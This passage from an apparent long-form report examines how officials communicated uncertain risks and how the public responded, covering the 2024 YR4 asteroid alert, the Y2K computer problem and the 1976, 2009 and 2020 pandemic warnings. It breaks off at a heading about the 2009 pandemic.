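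NASA and NEODyS were routinely publishing impact probabilities on the web by late December 2004, when they gave Apophis an almost 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. The alert lasted only a few days because astronomers again found the object in old images, as Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) describe in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December also left little room in the news for a hypothetical disaster. The quiet end of the alert is therefore weak evidence of how the public reacts to such figures.

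Binzel and his colleagues revised the wording of the scale in 2005. Level 1 changed from events "meriting careful monitoring" to "normal", and levels 2 to 4 changed from events "meriting concern" to those meriting "attention by astronomers". They also added that further observations would very likely return the asteroid to level 0. The astronomers had been discussing such changes before Apophis, after newspapers had exaggerated other minor alerts, so Apophis was at most part of the reason for the revision.

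Astronomers resolved the 1997 XF11 alarm in a day and the 2024 YR4 alarm about four weeks after the formal notice, yet the shorter alarm embarrassed them more. In 1998 an announcement went out before others had checked it, and specialists then contradicted one another, whereas in 2025 the groups compared their results before announcing anything. The three cases, spread over 27 years, cannot prove that the checking made the difference, but they suggest that a quick correction does not protect a warning's credibility if experts immediately reject it.

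### What people thought

Before 2024 YR4, surveys found that Americans wanted protection from asteroids but thought an impact was unlikely. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 60% said planetary defence should be a top priority for NASA, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). Only 12% said the same about sending people to the Moon. In another study, Americans ranked an asteroid impact as the second least likely of 100 dangers.

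Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, studied how such views relate to trust by surveying 2,997 people in the United States and Britain. They asked respondents to rank possible sources of information about asteroids, including scientists, heads of government, the UN secretary-general and private space companies. Trust in scientists was very high. People who trusted scientists more estimated the likelihood of an impact more accurately, while those who trusted them less thought an impact more likely. People who overestimated the danger were also more in favour of spending money to address it.

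These are correlations, so distrust may not have caused people to overestimate the danger. Still, people in this survey who distrusted scientists worried more about an unlikely disaster, whereas the argument about dismissal might suggest that they would worry less. The survey came nearly two years before 2024 YR4, however, and measured general trust rather than the effect of a warning.

No published poll appears to have asked the same people about their trust in NASA or ESA before, during and after the alert, so nobody can say whether or how that trust changed. The constantly changing odds may have reduced trust in the astronomers' competence, but the open publication of every change may have raised trust in their integrity. Wier and McAleavy note in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk* that few studies examine how the public sees the danger, and they plan to start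 their own interviews in spring 2027.

The closest thing to an evaluation is a review by Borzych, who calls the episode "generally a public relations success". Borzych was a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship in the NASA office that had run the response, and the office's current and former heads commissioned the work. He interviewed 36 specialists and officials and read some 900 emails. He also read 70 major news articles and found that most coverage was factual and that journalists gave NASA and ESA plenty of credit. His review is valuable as a record of what the agencies did and how the press reported it, but it does not measure what the public believed. The office also had an obvious interest in a favorable review of its own performance.

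Other accounts of the public mood are impressions. The Space Review mentioned "even some alarm", and the television station KTLA reported that the hype had raised many people's fears. NASA's posts on X each drew hundreds of thousands of views, which shows interest but could equally reflect fear or amusement. There were no reports of people rushing to buy supplies or leave threatened areas, but this is weak evidence against serious alarm because the possible impact was almost eight years away.

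### Why the warning did so little visible harm

One of the agencies' advantages was that they could hardly have hidden the danger even if they had wanted to. Observatories send their measurements to a public database, and the calculated odds appear on public websites. Kelly Fast, the head of NASA's planetary defence office, told a superior on 22 January that the asteroid might attract attention before it reached the reporting threshold, because the data were already public. Under the earlier argument for candour, concealment made no sense because discovery was almost certain. Openness also gave people less reason to suspect that officials knew more than they were saying.

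Having several groups do the calculations also helped. On 18 February NASA's figure was 3.1%, ESA's was 2.8% and NEODyS's was 2.3%. The figures were reassuringly close, but the differences showed that the groups were not simply copying one another. The groups were not fully independent, though, because they used the same observations and had compared in January how they treated doubtful data. According to Farnocchia's slides, they accepted minor differences but agreed to cross 1% at the same time. This avoided the confusion of one agency raising the alarm before another, but it required some coordination out of public view.

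People also knew roughly when to expect an answer. NASA told them that telescopes could follow the asteroid until April and that the odds would change as observations came in. If officials say beforehand that they will probably withdraw a warning, doing so looks like a correct forecast. This is a better explanation than tornado forecasters can give, because it comes before the false alarm rather than after it.

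Finally, nobody had caused the asteroid, so no company or ministry had a reason to deny the danger and no political party could blame another for it. Planetary defence programmes did stand to gain from the publicity, but agencies in several countries had reached similar results, which made it harder to accuse astronomers of using the warning to raise money. The public also did not have to leave home, buy anything or give up a holiday, so nobody made a sacrifice that turned out to be unnecessary.

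These explanations are all plausible, but they applied at the same time, so a single episode cannot show which mattered most. Officials were also less open than they appeared. NASA decided not to publicise its early work on stopping the asteroid, and one of its senior officials asked outside organisations not to post maps of where it might fall. He argued that the maps would be premature because they would contain large errors and the odds would probably soon drop. ESA advised its partners to be forthcoming with known facts but to avoid speculation, a rule that Sandman rejects.

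The most important thing the agencies left out was how hard it would have been to deflect 2024 YR4. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, Patrick Michel, who leads an ESA asteroid mission, said he thought deflecting it in under eight years was "not infeasible" but would have left no margin for error. He added that "we didn't really say" this to the public, because the experts were fairly sure the danger would pass. They were right, and the silence did them no harm. If the odds had kept rising, people would have learned that the agencies had been much less frank about their ability to deal with the danger than about the danger itself.

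### The case against bare percentages

Toshi Hirabayashi, a researcher in planetary defence, argues that the numbers were accurate but lacked the information people needed. In Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* (2025), he describes the questions he received from students and colleagues after the January notice. He suggests that scientists could have waited for more data or developed a better measure of the threat "before adding confusion and fear".

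There is good evidence that some people were confused. Borzych reports that journalists often asked why the probability kept changing. A newspaper redrew an amateur's fairly accurate map of the possible impact zone so that the zone covered several countries that had never been at risk, and smaller papers copied the new version. Even Hirabayashi's article appeared under a line stating that the chance of hitting the Earth had reached 3.8%. That was a later figure for the Moon, and the article correctly gives the peak for the Earth as 3.1%.

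Old figures also stayed in circulation. In June, Koshelenko (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that an astronomer still considered 2024 YR4 the most dangerous asteroid, with a 0.0017% chance of striking Earth in 2032. Three months later the news site bdnews24.com ran the headline *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon* (2026). By then NASA had ruled out collisions with both Earth and the moon. An agency that publishes a new estimate every day has to expect that people will keep quoting old ones.

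These examples support the claim that a percentage needs an explanation beside it, but they don't show that most people misread the odds, which nobody has measured. Experiments with other forecasts suggest that experts keep more credibility when they use numbers than when they use vague words, so adding an explanation is more sensible than dropping the number. An official could give the current odds, explain in a sentence why they may rise before they fall, and say when the answer is likely to come. NASA did some of this in its statements, but explanations of the shrinking line came mostly from scientists talking to journalists.

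If NASA and ESA had waited for better data and stayed silent at 2% while others published the figure, they would have looked evasive or incompetent. The raw observations were public, and amateurs were already making their own maps. The 1% threshold is already a compromise between waiting and announcing. For most of January the odds were available on a website, but the agencies did not call attention to them.

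New telescopes will strain this compromise. Borzych cites projections that two of them, the Vera Rubin Observatory and NASA's NEO Surveyor, will find about ten times as many near-Earth asteroids as astronomers find now. Specialists he consulted expected between several level 1 alerts a year and one a month, although the telescopes may also rule out impacts by many objects sooner. If alerts become common, the public may get used to them and understand them better, or may start to ignore them. Pollsters could find out by preparing a short questionnaire now and giving it to the same people at the next level 3 alert and again after the all-clear.

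The hardest case would be an asteroid that faded from view while its odds of impact were still high. This could have happened in 2025 with 2024 YR4. If its chance of impact had still been 2% when telescopes lost sight of it, astronomers might have had little to add until it returned in 2028. Meanwhile, governments would have had to decide whether to start building spacecraft to counter a threat that would probably disappear. Officials would have had to defend the same estimate for about three years to people in cities along the possible path, such as Lagos and Mumbai.

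## The year 2000 computer problem: what happens when the disaster does not come?

In the late 1990s governments warned that the year 2000 problem, also called Y2K or the millennium bug, might cause computers all over the world to fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Organisations spent at least $200 billion on repairs, and the date passed with hundreds of small faults and no disaster. People still disagree about whether the repairs removed a serious danger or there had never been much of one, whereas astronomers could show exactly why the odds of an asteroid strike fell to zero.

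### A fault of unknown size

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. That works as long as every date falls in the same century. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes a 104-year-old American, Mary Bandar, who in 1992 was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. She was born in 1888, and 92 minus 88 is 4. From 2000, the same subtraction would give almost everybody the wrong age, such as minus 65 for someone born in 1965.

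The repair was simple in principle. Programmers could store all four digits, or add a rule such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. But first they had to find every date, often in undocumented programs whose original programmers had left. The US Social Security Administration alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check.

Nobody knew how many other machines had the fault. Power stations, lifts and oil platforms contained billions of embedded chips, small built-in processors, and some of them kept track of the date. A British government report that Thomas cites found that about 5% of embedded systems failed tests in 1997, and that 50–80% of the more sophisticated ones did. In late 1998 experts expected 2–3% of chips to fail. By the last months of 1999 testing had cut the estimate to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology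 Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). If there were 30 billion chips in the world, a low estimate at the time, the expected number of failures fell from at least 600 million to 300,000.

Y2K was a speculative risk, even though everyone knew the cause and the date. No earlier case showed how many systems would fail at once or how far the failures would spread. Many companies would not say how their repairs were going, because they feared lawsuits and competitors. Ten months before the deadline, in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), Senators Robert Bennett and Christopher Dodd admitted that they could not predict what would happen and that "the data simply does not exist."

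### Koskinen's progress reports

President Bill Clinton set up a council on the problem in February 1998 and put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge. Koskinen needed managers to worry enough to pay for repairs, but he also had to keep households from panicking and emptying the banks and shops, which could cause shortages even if every computer worked.

From January 1999, Koskinen persuaded industries to publish quarterly progress reports. He recalls in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* that some of them, including the oil and gas industry, feared a panic if they admitted to being only 40% finished. Koskinen argued that the admission would make them more believable, because a dishonest industry would claim to be done. People who had read the honest early report would then trust a later one that said the work was complete.

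The Senate committee was more suspicious, and compared industries' self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests. Koskinen replied in November, in International Information Programs' *Text* (1999), that if that were so, everyone would have reported full marks long ago. His openness also depended on a 1998 law that limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith and kept their individual survey answers confidential, so the public mostly saw results for whole industries.

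People also wanted to know about their own town. Koskinen's council helped local leaders hold public meetings with the phone company, banks and emergency services, and he attended 23 of them. The council's telephone line had taken more than 100,000 calls by mid-April, according to the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion (1999).

American officials named both what they expected and what they thought would not happen.

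| Statement | Possible or expected | Unlikely or ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, February 1999 | Local power cuts, disrupted flights and trade, interrupted benefit payments in some states, worse trouble abroad | A long nationwide blackout, planes falling from the sky, wholesale failure of federal services |
| Koskinen, November 1999 | Some failures, especially where organisations had started late; brief disruptions like those after a storm | Nuclear weapons launching themselves, a halt to foreign trade, a federal takeover of key institutions |

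Koskinen advised households to keep at least three days' food and water, to save copies of important records, and to prepare early because a last-minute rush could overwhelm the shops. He told Congress that public overreaction was in some ways the greatest challenge, but that he did not want complacency either.

Koskinen also made a personal gesture by announcing in March 1999 that he would fly on New Year's Eve (Government Executive, *Y2K czar to fly New Year's Eve*, 1999). Airlines run on Greenwich Mean Time, so at midnight GMT, early evening in Washington, he was on a shuttle to New York with a few reporters. The gesture recalls John Gummer and the beefburger, but Koskinen had spent a year publishing what was still unfinished, and the result of his flight was known within the hour. A safe landing was not evidence that banks or power stations would keep working. Koskinen told Uenuma (2019),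 in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, that he "wouldn't have taken the flight" if nobody had worked on the problem.

### Contradictory advice in Britain

The British government had the same two audiences but addressed them less consistently. Its agency Action 2000 was mainly meant to make businesses act, but in December 1998 the agency's head, Gwynneth Flower, told the public to stock up on long-life milk, tinned food and biscuits. *Move made to halt hoarding for 2000* (Arthur, 1998) reported that the Cabinet Office promptly said there was "no reason to expect" disruption to supermarkets or essential services. Flower's advice embarrassed the government, although similar advice to keep three days' supplies was standard in Washington.

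Action 2000 still wanted to alarm people. In April 1999 its head of publicity, Elizabeth Allen, said that critics accused the agency of frightening the public, but that "we have not frightened them enough" (The Register, 1999). By then ministers were starting to reassure people instead. One government source told The Independent of a fear that people would withdraw their money because they thought bank computers would fail. In April Lord McIntosh, a government spokesman, pointed the public to a banking leaflet which said there would be ample banknotes and no need to hoard them (Hansard, 1999). The government then planned to send every home a leaflet warning against stockpiling.

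Robin Guenier of Taskforce 2000, a body set up under the previous government, complained that the leaflet trivialised the danger. He thought failures among growers, shippers and packers might disrupt food supplies weeks into the new year, according to Cult Education Institute's *Publicity campaign 'trivialises' Y2K*. Flower now defended reassurance, saying it kept people from putting extra strain on key services. Within about half a year, the same official had told the public to store food and then not to worry. No British poll as detailed as the American ones shows what people thought of this.

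### What the polls recorded

Gallup asked Americans about Y2K six times between June 1998 and mid-December 1999. The table combines Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected* (1998) with later results, including those on confidence in government, from Gallup (1999). All figures are percentages. In June 1998 interviewers did not offer "no problems" as an answer, so the first figure may be a little high compared with the rest.

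| Poll | Had heard a great deal | Expected major problems | Very or somewhat concerned | Would stockpile food and water | Would withdraw a large amount of cash | Confident the federal government would fix its systems in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | – | 48 | – | – | – | – |
| December 1998 | 39 | 34 | 56 | 26 | 31 | 68 |
| March 1999 | 56 | 21 | – | 39 | 30 | 73 |
| August 1999 | 64 | 11 | 36 | 36 | 25 | 81 |
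| November 1999 | 70 | 12 | – | 40 | 25 | – |
| December 1999 | 67 | 7 | 29 | 42 | 21 | – |

As people heard more about the year 2000 problem, they expected less harm from it. The share who thought banking systems were likely to fail dropped from 63% to 34% in a year. Naming a danger therefore does not always spread alarm, even when meetings, reports and headlines about it continue for a year and a half.

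The polls do not show whether official candour calmed people. Repairs were making real progress over the same months, and much of what officials told the public in 1999 was good news, so people may have been reacting to the facts, to the reassurance or to the frankness of the earlier reports. Still, public expectations matched official ones fairly well. In September 1999 the Senate committee forecast "more inconveniences than tragedies", and Gallup found that most people were already choosing "minor problems" over either extreme.

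Confidence in the federal government rose by 13 points in nine months. The question was about one task, so it measured only trust in the government's competence at that task, not trust in its integrity. A poll for CBS News (1999), however, found the public increasingly sceptical that anyone would solve the problem by the end of the year, although only 18% expected major trouble.

### What people did

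The table shows that the share of people who said they would stockpile food and water rose from 26% to 42% even as their fears fell. Part of the increase may have been sensible, since officials were recommending modest supplies, but people were also preparing for how others might react. In a December 1999 poll of 515 people in the Chicago area, about a third planned to store food and 36% to withdraw extra cash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999). Many of them expected no computer failures but wanted supplies in case their neighbours emptied the supermarkets.

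Media researchers call the belief behind this the third-person effect. People tend to think that the news influences others more than it influences them. Americans surveyed in the weeks before New Year 2000 said that reports about Y2K influenced them less than they influenced others. Someone who believes this may buy tinned food because she expects other people to rush to the shops, even if she isn't afraid of computers failing. More reassurance about computers will not change her mind. She needs to hear that the shops and banks could cope with a rush. The Federal Reserve planned for one, assuming that each household would withdraw an average of $500.

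Gallup's figures for planned behaviour depended heavily on how interviewers asked the question. When they read out a list of precautions in December 1999, 51% of people said they would avoid flying or already had. When they asked the other half of the sample to name their own precautions, 1% mentioned avoiding flying. The unprompted figure for food stayed between 20% and 23% all year. Gallup (1999) predicted in November that the unprompted answers would be the better guide to behaviour.

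That prediction seems to have been right. In CBS News' *Poll* (2000), conducted on 2 January 2000, about a quarter of 707 Americans said they had stocked up on food or water, and 61% said they had done nothing to prepare. The polls don't measure how much cash people withdrew.

These answers may make the public look calmer than it had been. On 2 January, only 16% said they had been very or somewhat worried about serious problems, but two weeks before the new year 29% had told Gallup they were concerned. Differences in the questions' wording may explain some of the gap. People may also have preferred to forget worrying about something that did not happen, and some may have forgotten that they stored bottled water. Even so, if a quarter of the public stored supplies that officials had recommended, this shows preparedness rather than alarm.

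### Were the repairs necessary?

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted. Australia alone spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. He thinks organisations should have repaired a few essential systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

His main evidence is that countries and businesses that did little to prepare had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and dealt only with critical systems, yet Italy had no serious problems. The Senate committee had reported that more than 40% of America's 14 million small firms planned to do nothing, but few of them reported failures in January 2000.

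Quiggin also thinks people could have known in advance that the disaster would not come. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations began to process dates in the following year. Nobody reported a failure in a critical system that year, so Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This is a good argument against predictions of mass collapse, but it doesn't rule out a few critical failures. If the expected number for 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and Gartner's estimate would then imply five or six in 2000. Many organisations had also finished repairs by then, so 1999 was partly a test of repaired systems.

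He attributes the spending to the blame managers could face. A manager who proposed waiting would gain little if it worked and might face a lawsuit if it did not, while one who repaired everything could credit the repairs when nothing went wrong. Koskinen came close to agreeing when he said, in International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2000), that "Look how much money I saved" would not have been an acceptable answer after a failure.

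Thomas, who led Y2K services for the consultants Deloitte & Touche, replies by listing faults that engineers found before 2000. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler tried the same at a car factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates and that 4% of those, or about three controllers, would go wrong. This fits Quiggin's view that faults were rare, but Kraft had to test hundreds of controllers to find them, and said it would have had to stop production on any line with a faulty one.

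"Fix on failure" also works only if somebody notices the failure. In 2000 a computer system used by nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The error came to light only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. But repairs caused failures too. On New Year's Eve, a botched fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

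Thomas and Koskinen argue that late starters did well because they benefited from work others had done. Suppliers issued corrected software to all their customers, often free. Early starters paid for tools that cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or more per line of code to a few pennies. They also learned which systems did not need repair. Koskinen said engineers spent about a year testing lifts before concluding that the lifts were safe, and after that nobody else had to test them. Many poorer countries also ran their power and telephone networks on equipment that was not digital.

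Quiggin objects that a patch from America could not have saved Italy if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, as officials had said. If a patch could have saved Italy, he argues, Australia should have waited for one too. His point about devices is strong against the early warnings about embedded chips, since the chips turned out to be mostly harmless. Waiting could have worked for one country but not for all, because somebody had to write the patches. A large bank with millions of lines of its own code also could not have downloaded a repair in December 1999.

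Italy is also a weaker comparison than it looks, because it did spend money on the problem. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center that put Italy's spending in 1999 at about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The United States had started earlier, so the gap over the whole period was probably wider. The count of failures is unreliable too. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

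The two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin accepts that a vigorous effort on essential systems was justified, and Thomas accepts that consultants, suppliers and apocalyptic sects exaggerated the threat. Thomas recalls suppliers who refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock. Both men had something to defend, since Quiggin had called the problem overblown in the Australian press in 1999 and Thomas had sold repairs. They still disagree about how much of the work beyond the essential systems was worth doing. Three kinds of evidence could settle this.

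| Evidence | If the repairs prevented serious failures | If the danger was never serious |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired copies of ordinary systems, run with the clock set forward | Many stop or make costly errors | Few do |
| Similar organisations with and without the suppliers' patches | Those without fail more often | Both do about equally well |
| Countries that started late | They do well only if they used others' patches or had few digital systems | They do well in any case |

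Engineers collected plenty of the first kind of evidence, but people remember and retell the tests that went badly. A random sample would have shown how typical the Swedish reactor was. Nobody seems to have gathered the second kind systematically, and the evidence on late starters fits either explanation. Governments made little effort to find out. Quiggin notes that Australia's official account ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. The Senate committee judged the American spending necessary, but found the lack of trouble abroad "somewhat surprising".

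### The preparedness paradox and its limit

Koskinen had predicted that if things went well, everyone would ask what the fuss had been about, so he called his post the greatest "bag holder job in the world". This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which a successful warning later seems unnecessary.

Officials cannot use the paradox to prove that a warning was right, though, because there would also be no disaster if the danger had never been real. Suppose someone thinks there was a 50% chance that the danger was real and that, if it was, the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing disaster. After a quiet New Year, her estimate of the chance that the danger was never real should rise only from 50% to about 51%.

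News from places that did not prepare is far more informative. If she thinks such places had only a 20% chance of escaping a real danger, their escape should raise her confidence that the danger was never real to 84%. If she thinks shared patches raised that chance to 70%, her confidence should rise only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why so much of the argument over Y2K is about Italy and free software.

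Officials who expect to face the paradox can prepare by recording what their tests find in unrepaired systems, and by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired to see how many fail. With Y2K this would have cost very little. It is much harder with a danger that has no date or that officials can't simulate by setting a clock forward.

### Trust and reputation

At first, while the repair work was fresh in their minds, most Americans credited it with preventing serious problems. In the CBS News poll of 2 January, 63% said there had been few problems because of the time and effort spent fixing them, and 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports that five days earlier, 59% had called the warnings necessary precautions and 38% had called them overreactions. People may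 have credited the repairs because many had followed them for a year or had seen them at their own workplace.

The episode's reputation then got worse. An Associated Press story published by News On 6, *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* (2000), described it as "just a fading memory for most people" by December 2000. Two decades on, the Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* reported that people remember it largely as a joke, if at all. Thomas complains that people now cite it as a reason to ignore experts, for example on climate change.

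Jokes about Y2K do not measure trust, however. People can laugh at Y2K and still believe the next official warning, and those who cite it against climate scientists may have distrusted them already. Pollsters in January 2000 asked about the repairs, not about trust in government or experts in general. Later polls on general trust cannot show whether Y2K had a lasting effect, because the disputed presidential election of 2000 and the attacks of September 2001 could each have changed Americans' trust in government far more than a computer fault that most of them never noticed.

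## Pandemics: is it worse to warn too much or too little?

The Y2K deadline came only once, but pandemics keep coming back, and governments have misjudged them in both directions. The table compares three episodes.

| | Swine flu, United States, 1976 | H1N1 flu, Britain, 2009 | Covid-19, Britain, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials said | There was a "very real possibility" of a dangerous epidemic | As many as 65,000 people might die in a reasonable worst case | For years, that pandemic flu was the top risk, with little about other new viruses |
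| What happened | One soldier died and no epidemic followed | 457 people died | More than 200,000 people died |
| What people did | More than 40 million had the vaccine | Fewer than four in ten people in England's medical risk groups had the vaccine | Most people obeyed a lockdown that planners had never prepared for |
| What researchers measured of trust | Almost nothing | Attitudes during the outbreak, but not lasting effects | Changes over weeks and months, in repeated surveys |

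### 1976: the pandemic that never came

In January 1976 flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified the virus in his case and three others as swine flu. Scientists blamed a similar virus for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to this type of virus. Tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught swine flu from one another, but investigators found no such spread anywhere else in the world.

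*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs the government's response from files and interviews. On 10 March the CDC's outside advisers met to discuss the virus. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting. One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted more evidence of spread before anyone was vaccinated. The others agreed that the country should prepare to vaccinate everybody.

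The advisers' private figures led to very different thresholds for vaccinating everyone. Suppose failing to vaccinate before a pandemic would do *W* of harm and an unnecessary campaign would do *U*. If *p* is the chance of a pandemic, vaccinating everyone is the better choice when *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *U*. At 20%, *W* has to be more than four times *U*, but at 2% it has to be more than 49 times *U*. A repeat of 1918 would probably have met either condition. The advisers did not expect one, because antibiotics would save many patients and the virus had been mild when doctors last saw it in people, in the 1920s.

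Stockpiling the vaccine would have changed the comparison, since nobody would have risked side effects until the virus reappeared. David Sencer, the CDC's director, and Donald Millar, who managed the campaign, wrote in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that officials did not wait because they feared the disease would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. Officials in some sceptical states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have organised it within two months. Neither side could prove its case, because the virus never came back.

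On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child", while admitting that "no one knows exactly how serious this threat could be". Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines, were at his side. It was an election year, and some CDC staff told a CBS reporter that mass vaccination was unjustified. CBS journalists concluded that the programme was political. Neustadt and Fineberg found that it was not, but Sencer and Millar came to think that Ford's prominent role had been a mistake because it encouraged suspicion and made the programme harder to change or stop.

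The vague warning was also hard to scale down. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability "unknown". This was accurate, but no new cases had appeared and most specialists thought the odds were falling every week. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability described as unknown cannot be lowered. If officials had announced a 10% chance in March, they could have revised it to 3% in July, much as NASA later revised its estimate for the asteroid.

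A Gallup poll found that by the end of August, 93% of Americans had heard of the programme and 53% intended to have the vaccine. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after their injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination, and news agencies started counting deaths. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. Millar explained that of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74, 10 to 12 die each day. If a million people of that age had the injection, 100 to 120 of them would die within a day by coincidence.

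Officials had expected such deaths but had not warned the public, partly because they thought a warning might discourage people from getting vaccinated. Reporters found the deaths first, so the officials' explanation sounded like an excuse. The scare did not stop the campaign. About 2.4 million people were vaccinated that week, and 6.4 million in the second week of November. Pittsburgh eventually vaccinated nearly 43% of its adults, compared with 23% in Philadelphia, so the scare cannot have been the main influence on local turnout. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that energetic local officials made more difference, but had too little evidence to be sure.

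In late November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. Early estimates suggested that vaccinated people were 11 times as likely to develop it as others. Their risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it about 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, that is roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. During a pandemic, the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed that risk, but without one, vaccination had little benefit. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

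It is uncertain how much the episode reduced trust. Neustadt and Fineberg admit that nobody had good information about its effect on the general public, but they did find damage among journalists, doctors and politicians. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency the press considered above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". From their interviews, they predicted that people would accuse the agency of crying wolf when it next proposed a new preventive programme, but the people they interviewed worked much closer to the affair than most Americans did.

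Sencer, who lost his job, and Millar still believed in 2006 that it was "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction". Both had reputations to defend, but they conceded that the decision to start vaccinating was open to serious question. Neustadt and Fineberg objected less to the warning than to the commitment to vaccinate that came with it. Manufacturers needed an order within weeks, but officials could have waited to decide whether to vaccinate anyone, and could have told the public what evidence would make them start.

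### 2009: 65,000 deaths or 457

In 2008 the British government publicly named a flu pandemic as the greatest threat to the country. Its planners had in mind H5N1, a bird flu virus that infects few people but often kills them. When a new H1N1 virus, swine flu, reached Britain in April 2009, many officials and journalists therefore expected "the big one", according to *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, an official review of the response (Hine, 2010).

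On 16 July Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, cited a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. He had carefully explained that such figures were for planning and were not predictions. Some journalists reported this faithfully, but others wrote alarming headlines, and people got the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. Officials later cut the figure sharply, and the toll stood at 457 by March 2010. The Independent wrote in *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* that warnings of 65,000 deaths had "proved far too pessimistic", treating a planning scenario as a forecast.

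Planners reach such large numbers by multiplying several pessimistic assumptions. In a 2014 risk assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), up to half the population falls ill and up to 2.5% of those people die, which gives 750,000 deaths in a population of 60 million. Each assumption may be plausible, but the combination is much less so. If an outbreak had a 10% chance of being that infectious and, independently, a 10% chance of being that deadly, it would have only a 1% chance of being both. The assessment included the total despite its own caveat that combining the figures "can be misleading".

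Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, objected that the government published no estimate besides the worst case, so people could compare it only with the mild illness they saw around them. She wrote that the gap between the two "could have risked" damaging the government's credibility. She did not conclude that officials should have hidden the worst case, which hospitals needed for planning. She recommended also publishing best estimates of infections and deaths at regular intervals, so that no single figure would be big news and people would get used to seeing the estimates change. The British government still uses the phrase "reasonable worst case", which she wanted officials to reconsider because it makes a very unlikely outcome sound fairly likely.

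Overall, Hine praised the official communication as open about uncertainty, and the government's own polling found that people were very satisfied with the amount of information. She had three months to complete her review and relied mainly on documents and interviews with almost 100 people, many of them officials. The review is good evidence of how the figures caused confusion, but she did not measure whether they reduced trust.

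James Rubin and colleagues surveyed 997 people in Britain by telephone in May 2009, before the 65,000 figure came out, and published the results in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. About 38% had followed advice such as washing their hands more often, and only 5% had avoided places or people. Those who trusted the authorities were more likely to have followed the advice, and those who thought the outbreak had been exaggerated were less likely to. People were surveyed only once, so the results cannot show whether trust led them to act.

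Low vaccine uptake later in the year is weak evidence of distrust. By the time the vaccine arrived in October, most people could see that the illness was usually mild, so declining it might have been sensible. Hine also heard that some doctors and nurses privately told friends and patients that they had doubts about the vaccine's safety. She thought officials could have done more to explain how manufacturers had tested it.

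The aftermath was worse in France. Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues found that the share of French adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from below 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. The French government had ordered enough vaccine for everybody and opened special vaccination centres instead of relying on family doctors, but few people came. The rise in unfavourable views is the best evidence from these episodes that an excessive response can do lasting harm. It does not show that the warning caused the harm, because the purchase, the centres and a public argument about drug companies all came at the same time. Britain also ordered enough vaccine for its whole population, but Hine found vaccination there calm and orderly.

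### Was the 2009 pandemic "fake"?

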